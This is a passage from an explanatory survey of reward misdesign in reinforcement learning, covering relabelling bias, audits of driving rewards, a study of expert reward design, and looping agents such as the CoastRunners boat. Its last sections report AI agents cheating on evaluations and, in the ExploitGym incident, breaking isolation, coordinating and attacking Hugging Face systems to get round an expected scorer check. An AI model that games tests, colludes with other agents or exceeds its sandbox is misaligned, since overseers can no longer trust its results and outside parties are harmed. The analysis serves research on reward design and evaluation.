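They propose training on the levels where the agent's *regret*, the best possible return minus the agent's own, is greatest. In the grid, the agent's regret is 0 when the goal is (3, 3) and 0.9 when it is (1, 3), so training would switch to (1, 3) until the agent stopped ignoring the goal. They prove in their second theorem that a policy whose worst regret is within a given error of the minimum does almost as well as the best policy on any mix of the levels considered.

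In practice, a second program has to find the high-regret levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three kinds of maze, varying the share of informative levels from 0.001 to 10 per cent. With ordinary training, agents pursued the substitute until the share reached about 10 per cent in two of the mazes and about 1 per cent in the third. The strongest regret-based method avoided the problem at every share above zero, but it was given the best possible return in each level. When it had to estimate that return from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex maze. All the methods also need a correct reward in the rare levels, which a designer is least likely to have checked.

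### Relabelling that hides the risk

A learning method can also distort a correct reward directly. Relabelling replays a failed attempt as if the agent had been aiming for the state it reached, which distorts the reward when outcomes are uncertain.

Suppose an agent can take a safe route that reaches the goal on its third action, or a risky action that is equally likely to reach the goal at once or enter a dead end. Under the goal bonus, the safe route is worth 0.81 and the risky action 0.5. The reward therefore favours the route that is more likely to succeed, although discounting sometimes favours a gamble instead.

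Suppose the agent tries the risky action 100 times. It keeps each attempt with its original goal and adds four copies whose goal is the state that attempt reached, a common setting. The 50 successes produce 200 copies that still have the real goal, and all of them succeed. The 50 failures produce 200 copies whose goal is the dead end, which provide no information about the real goal. The agent therefore has 300 records of trying for the real goal, of which 250 succeed, and estimates the risky action at 0.83. The safe route always succeeds, so its estimate stays at 0.81, and the agent chooses the risky action. With three copies instead of four, the risky action's estimate would be 0.80 and the agent would correctly choose the safe route. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

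Blier and Ollivier (2021) prove in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* that this can happen in any finite environment. They add one action that moves the agent to a random state and freezes it there. In the nine-cell grid, this action would reach the goal one time in nine. Whenever the agent takes it, relabelling counts the action as a good way to reach the state where the agent landed. They prove that relabelling overestimates the action's value from every state and for every goal, and in their experiments the agent learned to choose it every time.

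They also give the best defence of relabelling, which is that it has no such bias if outcomes are certain and the agent can reach every goal from every starting state. Many simulated robot tasks meet these conditions, which fits the method's good record on them.

When outcomes are uncertain, Blier and Ollivier replace relabelling with a rule called δ-DQN, which updates the value estimates twice after each step. It first raises the estimate for whatever goal the current state satisfies, so the agent learns even from a failed attempt. It then draws another goal at random and updates the estimate for that goal from the next state's estimate, without adding any reward. Because the outcome doesn't affect which goal is drawn, a move into the dead end counts against the risky action as often as it should.

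δ-DQN learned to reach goals in a simple continuous world that included the freezing action, where relabelling failed. But in the worlds where relabelling worked at all, it learned faster. It also succeeded at pushing a box with a simulated robot arm, where δ-DQN learned nothing. Removing the bias cost Blier and Ollivier much of what made relabelling useful.

*USHER* (Schramm, Deng and colleagues, 2022) keeps relabelling but corrects its proportions. It weights each record by the chance of reaching its goal before the action's outcome was known, divided by the chance afterwards. In the example, a relabelled success with the risky action gets a weight of about one half. *USHER* also draws a small share of goals at random, which brings back some failed attempts at the real goal. These rare records get large weights. The weighted average is 0.5, which is correct.

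The agent also has to learn these chances, and very large weights make learning unstable. Schramm and colleagues therefore limited the weights, and got their best results with a limit so tight that it reintroduced some of the bias. In their simplest test, a robot can take a short path over a square that has a 75 per cent chance of stopping it, or a longer path without risk. An agent trained with ordinary relabelling prefers the short path. Across several simulated and robotic tasks with uncertain outcomes, they report that their method counteracts the bias and learns about as efficiently as ordinary relabelling.

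The bias matters most where a failed gamble does lasting harm. *Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning* applies relabelling to tasks with regions to avoid, and gives a car hitting a pedestrian as an example of an irreversible failure. If the outcomes in such a task are uncertain, the agent may underestimate how often a short route leads into a hazard, even when SAT specifies that hazard correctly.

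## Surveys of reward design and reports of unintended behaviour

Researchers wrote many of the faulty rewards described so far to study a particular fault, but designers make the same mistakes in rewards they intend to work. One group of researchers looked for such mistakes in published papers, and another watched experts design a reward for a small task.

### An audit of driving rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train driving agents. They included every such paper they could find at leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus some from venues that specialise in autonomous driving. They studied ten of the papers more closely, asking the authors for details missing from the text, and then applied eight checks to the rewards. A reward that fails any of the first four checks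 has a fault, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | Papers that failed |
|---|---|
| Adds rewards that could change the best policy | 13 of 19, and arguably 2 more |
| Ranks a worse drive above a better one | 7 of 9 |
| Accepts too much risk | 9 of 9 |
| Has a loophole that agents learn to use | 1 mild case |
| Leaves out an outcome that matters | no count |
| Counts the same outcome twice | no count |
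| Designers tuned the reward by trial and error | 8 of 8 |
| Paper describes the task incompletely | 9 of 10 |

The totals vary because collisions were impossible in one of the ten tasks, and only eight groups explained how they had designed their reward.

The first check is for rewards that depend on how the agent drives and not on what the drive achieves. Some papers included a reward for staying near the middle of the lane or for overtaking. Another included a penalty for every lane change, which discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the ten papers studied closely had rewards of this kind. None of the eight separated them from the task reward or offered a guarantee, like the one for potential-based shaping, that they leave the best policy unchanged. The lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that the best policy changed, and Knox and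 colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as an added reward is partly subjective.

For the second check, they compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They assumed that anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashes a higher return.

One of the seven comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator. The agent earned 1 for each metre of progress along the shortest route and 0.05 for each km/h of speed it gained. It lost up to 0.00002 for collision damage, and up to 2 each for overlapping the pavement or the other lane. Knox and colleagues assumed a one-kilometre trip at 60 km/h and no discounting:

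crash halfway: 500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2 = 501

stay parked: 0

complete the trip: 1,000 + 3 = 1,003

The collision penalty would have to be about 25 million times larger for parking to score higher than crashing. Discounting doesn't solve the problem either. The first author of the CARLA paper thought the discount factor γ had probably been 0.99. With that value, if each step lasts a tenth of a second and the car drives at a constant 60 km/h, the crash returns about 95 per cent as much as the complete trip, because discounting removes almost all the reward from the second half.

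The complete trip still has the highest return, so the wrong ranking doesn't prove that the reward disagrees with the goal. But the ranking matters when the car might not arrive, because this reward gives driving a higher return than parking even if every trip ends in a crash halfway.

### How many crashes a reward accepts

Two rewards ranked parking above crashing, and for these Knox and colleagues calculated how much risk the reward accepts. They looked for the chance of success p at which driving and parking have the same expected return:

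return if parked = p × return on arrival + (1 − p) × return after a crash

One of the two rewards closely resembles the step penalty. The agent has to cross an intersection and receives −0.01 per step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. Waiting until the 20-second limit returns −1, crossing returns 0.8 and crashing returns −10.1, so setting off and waiting have equal expected returns when the probability of crossing safely, p, is about 0.83. An agent that maximises expected return should therefore set off even if it crashes on almost one trip in six.

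This reward also satisfies Zhou and colleagues' rule for goals and obstacles. At the paper's γ of 0.99, an endless run of ordinary steps has a discounted return of −1, which lies between the −10 for a collision and the +1 for success. The rule guarantees that no other policy dominates the optimal one, but it doesn't limit the risk of a crash. If the designer wanted the car to drive only if it would crash less than once in a million trips, the collision penalty would have to be about 1.8 million.

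Under the other reward, the strictest of the nine, one crash per kilometre was acceptable. By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes about 2,000 times less often than that. Knox and colleagues note that real-world safety standards don't apply to one of the nine rewards, which was for a racing video game.

A realistic crash penalty could stop the agent from learning, because an untrained agent crashes often and such a large penalty could teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues accept this risk, but argue that the designer should address it in the training method without changing the definition of the task. Training could begin with a policy that already drives fairly well, or with a small penalty that rises to its true value as the agent improves.

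On the last check, only one of the ten papers gave the full reward, the discount factor, the ending rule and the length of a time step. Readers need these to work out which policy has the highest return, and so to verify that the reward agrees with the goal. The audit covers a small field up to about 2021, so its percentages don't describe reward design in general or current practice.

### Thirty experts and a small grid

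All eight groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward until the trained agent behaved well. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found that 92 per cent of 24 practitioners had also used trial and error for their most recent reward. They then studied how well this method works.

The 30 participants came from four American research universities. All had done research with reinforcement learning or taken a course that covered it in depth, and more than half were PhD students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings for a task called Hungry Thirsty. The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming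 thirsty. The goal is for the agent to be hungry on as few of the 200 steps as possible.

The participants set the reward by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. However, 97 per cent of the participants submitted something more complicated.

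To rule out poor training as a cause, Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy for each submitted reward directly from the rules of the grid, then compared its score on the real goal with that of the best policy for the correct reward. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83 per cent of the rewards led to equally good policies. When they were in opposite corners, only 47 per cent did, so 53 per cent of participants had submitted a reward whose best policy fails the task in at least one layout.

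One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and relieving thirst mattered more than relieving hunger. The participant therefore set rewards of 1 for neither, 0.3 for hunger alone, −0.35 for thirst alone and −1 for both. Each reward is reasonable for its state considered alone, but the best policy under this reward function is to stay at the water and drink forever.

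A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in the smaller of the study's two grids. An agent at the food can eat for about ten steps before it gets thirsty, earning 10. It then walks to the water hungry and thirsty, earning −9, and walks back hungry, earning 2.7. The trip earns 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, even if the agent never gets thirsty on the way back. Staying at the water earns 0.3 on every step without thirst, and still averages 0.17 per step if the agent is thirsty on one step in ten.

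Booth and colleagues attribute the invalid rewards mainly to participants choosing each number by judging how good a state was. In their transcripts, 83 per cent of participants did this, while only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time. A learning algorithm maximises the sum, so a mildly good state that the agent can stay in may yield more total reward than a very good one that it has to keep leaving.

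The study was limited to one task, and an hour is much less time than a real project would allow. Participants could also earn a $10 bonus if their trained agent was among the ten best, so they had an incentive to produce a good agent rather than a reward function whose best policy was the intended one.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Trial and error can also produce a reward that works only with the algorithm the designer used. Booth and colleagues studied the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layout. They retrained agents on all of these participants' rewards with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68 per cent), a reward that the participant had tried and abandoned did clearly better than the submitted one with at least one of the algorithms.

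The gap was sometimes very large. With one algorithm, the agent averaged about 28 hunger-free steps per episode under a reward that a participant had abandoned, but 0.2 under the one the participant submitted. The 68 per cent also includes some fairly small differences, because Booth and colleagues counted any difference above 20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes, which is an average of 4 steps per 200-step episode.

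A larger experiment without participants supports the same conclusion. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards for Hungry Thirsty and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did on the real goal. They then changed one setting, trained new agents and compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ_b, which is 1 when two rankings are the same, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The value of τ_b was 0.07 between the rankings for discount factors γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8.

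Changing γ can change which policy is best, so some of that reshuffling could reflect real differences between the rewards. The learning rate, which controls how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates, does not affect which policy is best, but changing it from 0.25 to 0.05 gave a correlation of only 0.11. A designer who tests rewards by training agents is therefore mostly measuring how well each reward suits the current settings, and learns little about which reward agrees with the goal.

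### Scoring a reward against human rankings

Comparing the crashed car with the parked car requires no training. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) extends this idea to a list of outcomes. A person ranks the outcomes, the designer ranks them again by their return, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the two rankings match. An outcome can be a single route or a set of routes with probabilities, such as crossing an intersection with a one-in-six chance of a crash.

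The coefficient uses Kendall's τ_b. Take every pair of outcomes and let C be the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders. Let H be the number of pairs that only the person ranks as equal, and R the number that only the reward ranks as equal. Then

τ_b = (C − D)/√((C + D + H)(C + D + R))

For the CARLA reward, a person would rank the complete trip first, the parked car second and the crash last. The reward ranks the crash above the parked car, so two pairs match and one doesn't, giving a score of (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. The measure also detects that the undiscounted goal bonus does not depend on speed. The bonus gives a two-step route and a four-step route the same return. If a person prefers the two-step route, and either route to never arriving, two pairs match and one is tied, giving a score of 2/√6 = 0.82.

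The score depends heavily on what is in the list. Suppose the list for CARLA had the parked car, the crash and eight complete trips, which the person and the reward ranked in the same order. Of the 45 pairs, 44 would match, and the score would rise to 0.96 even though the reward still had the same dangerous fault. A designer should therefore check which pairs are ranked differently as well as the score.

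A reward that agrees with the goal can still get a low score, because the score depends on how the reward ranks failures and agreement doesn't. A high score doesn't prove agreement either, since a reward can rank every listed outcome as the person does and still give a higher return to a loop that nobody listed. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* also cautions that the score may mislead the designer if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they really think. A follow-up paper, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), tests the measure as an aid for people who tune rewards by hand and extends it to programs that learn a reward from human judgements.

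### A bicycle, a racing car and a boat

Designers often don't discover a reward loop until they have trained an agent that uses it. Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated bicycle had to keep its balance and ride to a goal 1,000 metres away. The reward function rewarded progress towards the goal but did not penalise moving away from it, so the agent could collect more reward by riding in loops than by arriving. The goal was clear and easy to check, so the mismatch was between the reward and SAT. About twenty years later, other researchers used newer algorithms to train a single agent that rode to the target without shaping.

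The only loophole that Knox and colleagues found in their sample was a milder case, from a racing game. Jaritz and colleagues rewarded the car for its speed along the road, minus a penalty that grew with its distance from the middle. They wanted fast laps, but the fastest line through a bend usually cuts across the road. They reported that the car did not take the best lines, partly because it would "always try to remain in the track center". The car still drove round the track, so a test of only whether it finished would have missed the problem. The distance penalty ruled out some of the fastest actions, as the extra 0.01 for upward moves did in the grid.

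Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes in the driving papers. They suggest that designers had already removed such loopholes by trial and error before publishing, for example by changing the reward after seeing the agent drive in circles. Published papers may therefore contain fewer of these loopholes than designers encounter.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known loop, from the computer game CoastRunners. Most players take the goal to be finishing a boat race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, but none directly for progress around it. OpenAI's researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The trained agent found a lagoon where it circled, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire,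 ran into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

OpenAI also reports that the agent scored more by circling than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way. This is a counterexample to the claim that the reward agrees with the goal, and it means that more training would not have sent the boat to the finish. A comparison with human players wouldn't be enough to prove that the reward was at fault, because the players might have missed a better way to race.

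It is harder to say which mismatch occurred. If SAT means crossing the finish line, the reward disagreed with SAT. But the researchers never wrote a separate test for finishing. They measured success by the score, and the agent succeeded by that measure, so the mismatch was between the measure and the intended goal.

DeepMind (2020) presents the boat as a case of reward shaping, in which the points for targets changed the optimal policy because they were not potential-based. That explanation assumes another reward for finishing the race, but in OpenAI's account the score was the only reward. If the designers had made the points potential-based and added nothing else, every policy would have been optimal, and the reward would not have favoured finishing. They would have needed to add a reward for finishing the race, and could then have used the targets as guidance.

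Using the step penalty and ending the episode at the finish line would have removed the advantage of circling. This has the usual drawback that an untrained boat may almost never reach the finish by accident. OpenAI suggests other remedies, including learning from human demonstrations and asking people to evaluate some episodes. It also suggests working out a reward from many similar games, but warns that this can carry a mistake from one game into another. For example, an agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as minor even where it is dangerous.

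### A language model that cheats on its tests

More recent cases involve language models that work as agents, using a computer over many steps to complete a task. Most reports of their behaviour come from evaluations, in which the model receives no training or reward. A program called a scorer decides whether the model has completed the task, so it serves as the success test.

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

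METR intended GPT-5.6 Sol to solve each task within the task's rules. In some runs, the model instead exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method the task did not allow, for example to obtain information about the hidden tests. METR calls this cheating and detected more of it in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR's estimate of the model's ability depends almost entirely on how it counts these runs.

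| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, the usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The mismatch is between the scorer and the goal. If SAT includes the task's rules, a run that breaks them and still passes is a false positive. The highest figure in the table comes from counting all detected false positives as real successes, and it is at least 24 times the lowest.

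The lowest figure, which counts cheating as failure, may understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve those tasks properly. Any cheating that METR failed to detect would make the figure too high. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post before publication, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

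METR also thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can influence how often a model cheats. The rate it observed is therefore specific to this model and set-up, and the same model could cheat at a different rate under other instructions. METR tested the finished model and did not compare versions trained with different rewards, so we can't tell from its results which reward, if any, taught the model to cheat.

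### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these then attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

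OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. It grew out of a joint effort by many agents to find a general way to get a passing score without doing the task as intended.

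Many of the agents that began looking for a way to cheat had been given an impossible task. The benchmark's developers had unknowingly included some weaknesses that nobody could exploit in the required way, so no reachable state satisfied the goal. An agent that keeps trying to pass such a task can succeed only through a false positive. Removing impossible tasks would therefore remove one reason to look for errors in the scorer, although an agent with a possible task may still find cheating easier.

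The scorer's errors only partly explain the agents' behaviour, which also depended on how they expected to be scored. The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct flags without exploiting the software. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's scorer would have accepted these flags because it did not check how an agent had obtained them. But the agents' written reasoning assumed that the scorer would check the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, and they spent much of their later effort trying to get round this check. A designer can't learn what agents expect by examining only the scorer.

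That result also complicates the obvious remedy of a stricter test. A scorer that actually checked the method would have had fewer false positives, but the agents already expected such a check and looked for ways to defeat it. A stricter test helps only if the agent can't interfere with the test or the records it uses.

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records of individual agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. This was too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable. Their investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, but the researchers state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

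### Causes and frequencies

In the bicycle and boat examples, the designers knew the reward and could compare the return from looping with the return from reaching the goal. That comparison explains why a well-trained agent would loop. The boat's looping also depended on a training method that explored enough to find the lagoon and on targets that kept reappearing.

No such calculation is available for the agents in the July incident, because the investigation did not examine their training rewards. The agents may have cheated because training rewarded passing a test by any means, which made looking for weaknesses in the test a successful habit. Alternatively, training may have rewarded persistence on tasks that had honest solutions, and the agents then persisted in the same way on a task that had none. In that case the training reward could have agreed with its goal, as it did for the agents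 that ran past the coin. Some agents may also have cheated only because of messages from others.

A developer could separate these explanations by training otherwise identical models with different rewards and running them on the same impossible tasks, both alone and in contact with other agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal to investigate whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months and would need much more access than outside researchers usually have.

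The share of agents involved, about 1,200 out of tens of thousands, isn't a failure rate either, because those agents influenced one another. One agent set up the main message board, others found it, and a few coordinated the work of hundreds. The 700 that joined the attack are therefore closer to a single failure than to 700 independent ones, and the next run could have had none or many more.

Even a long series of such reports might not show whether the problem was growing or shrinking. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less often in tests, METR would consider whether they had learned to avoid detection, which it does not think an ordinary pre-release evaluation could rule out.
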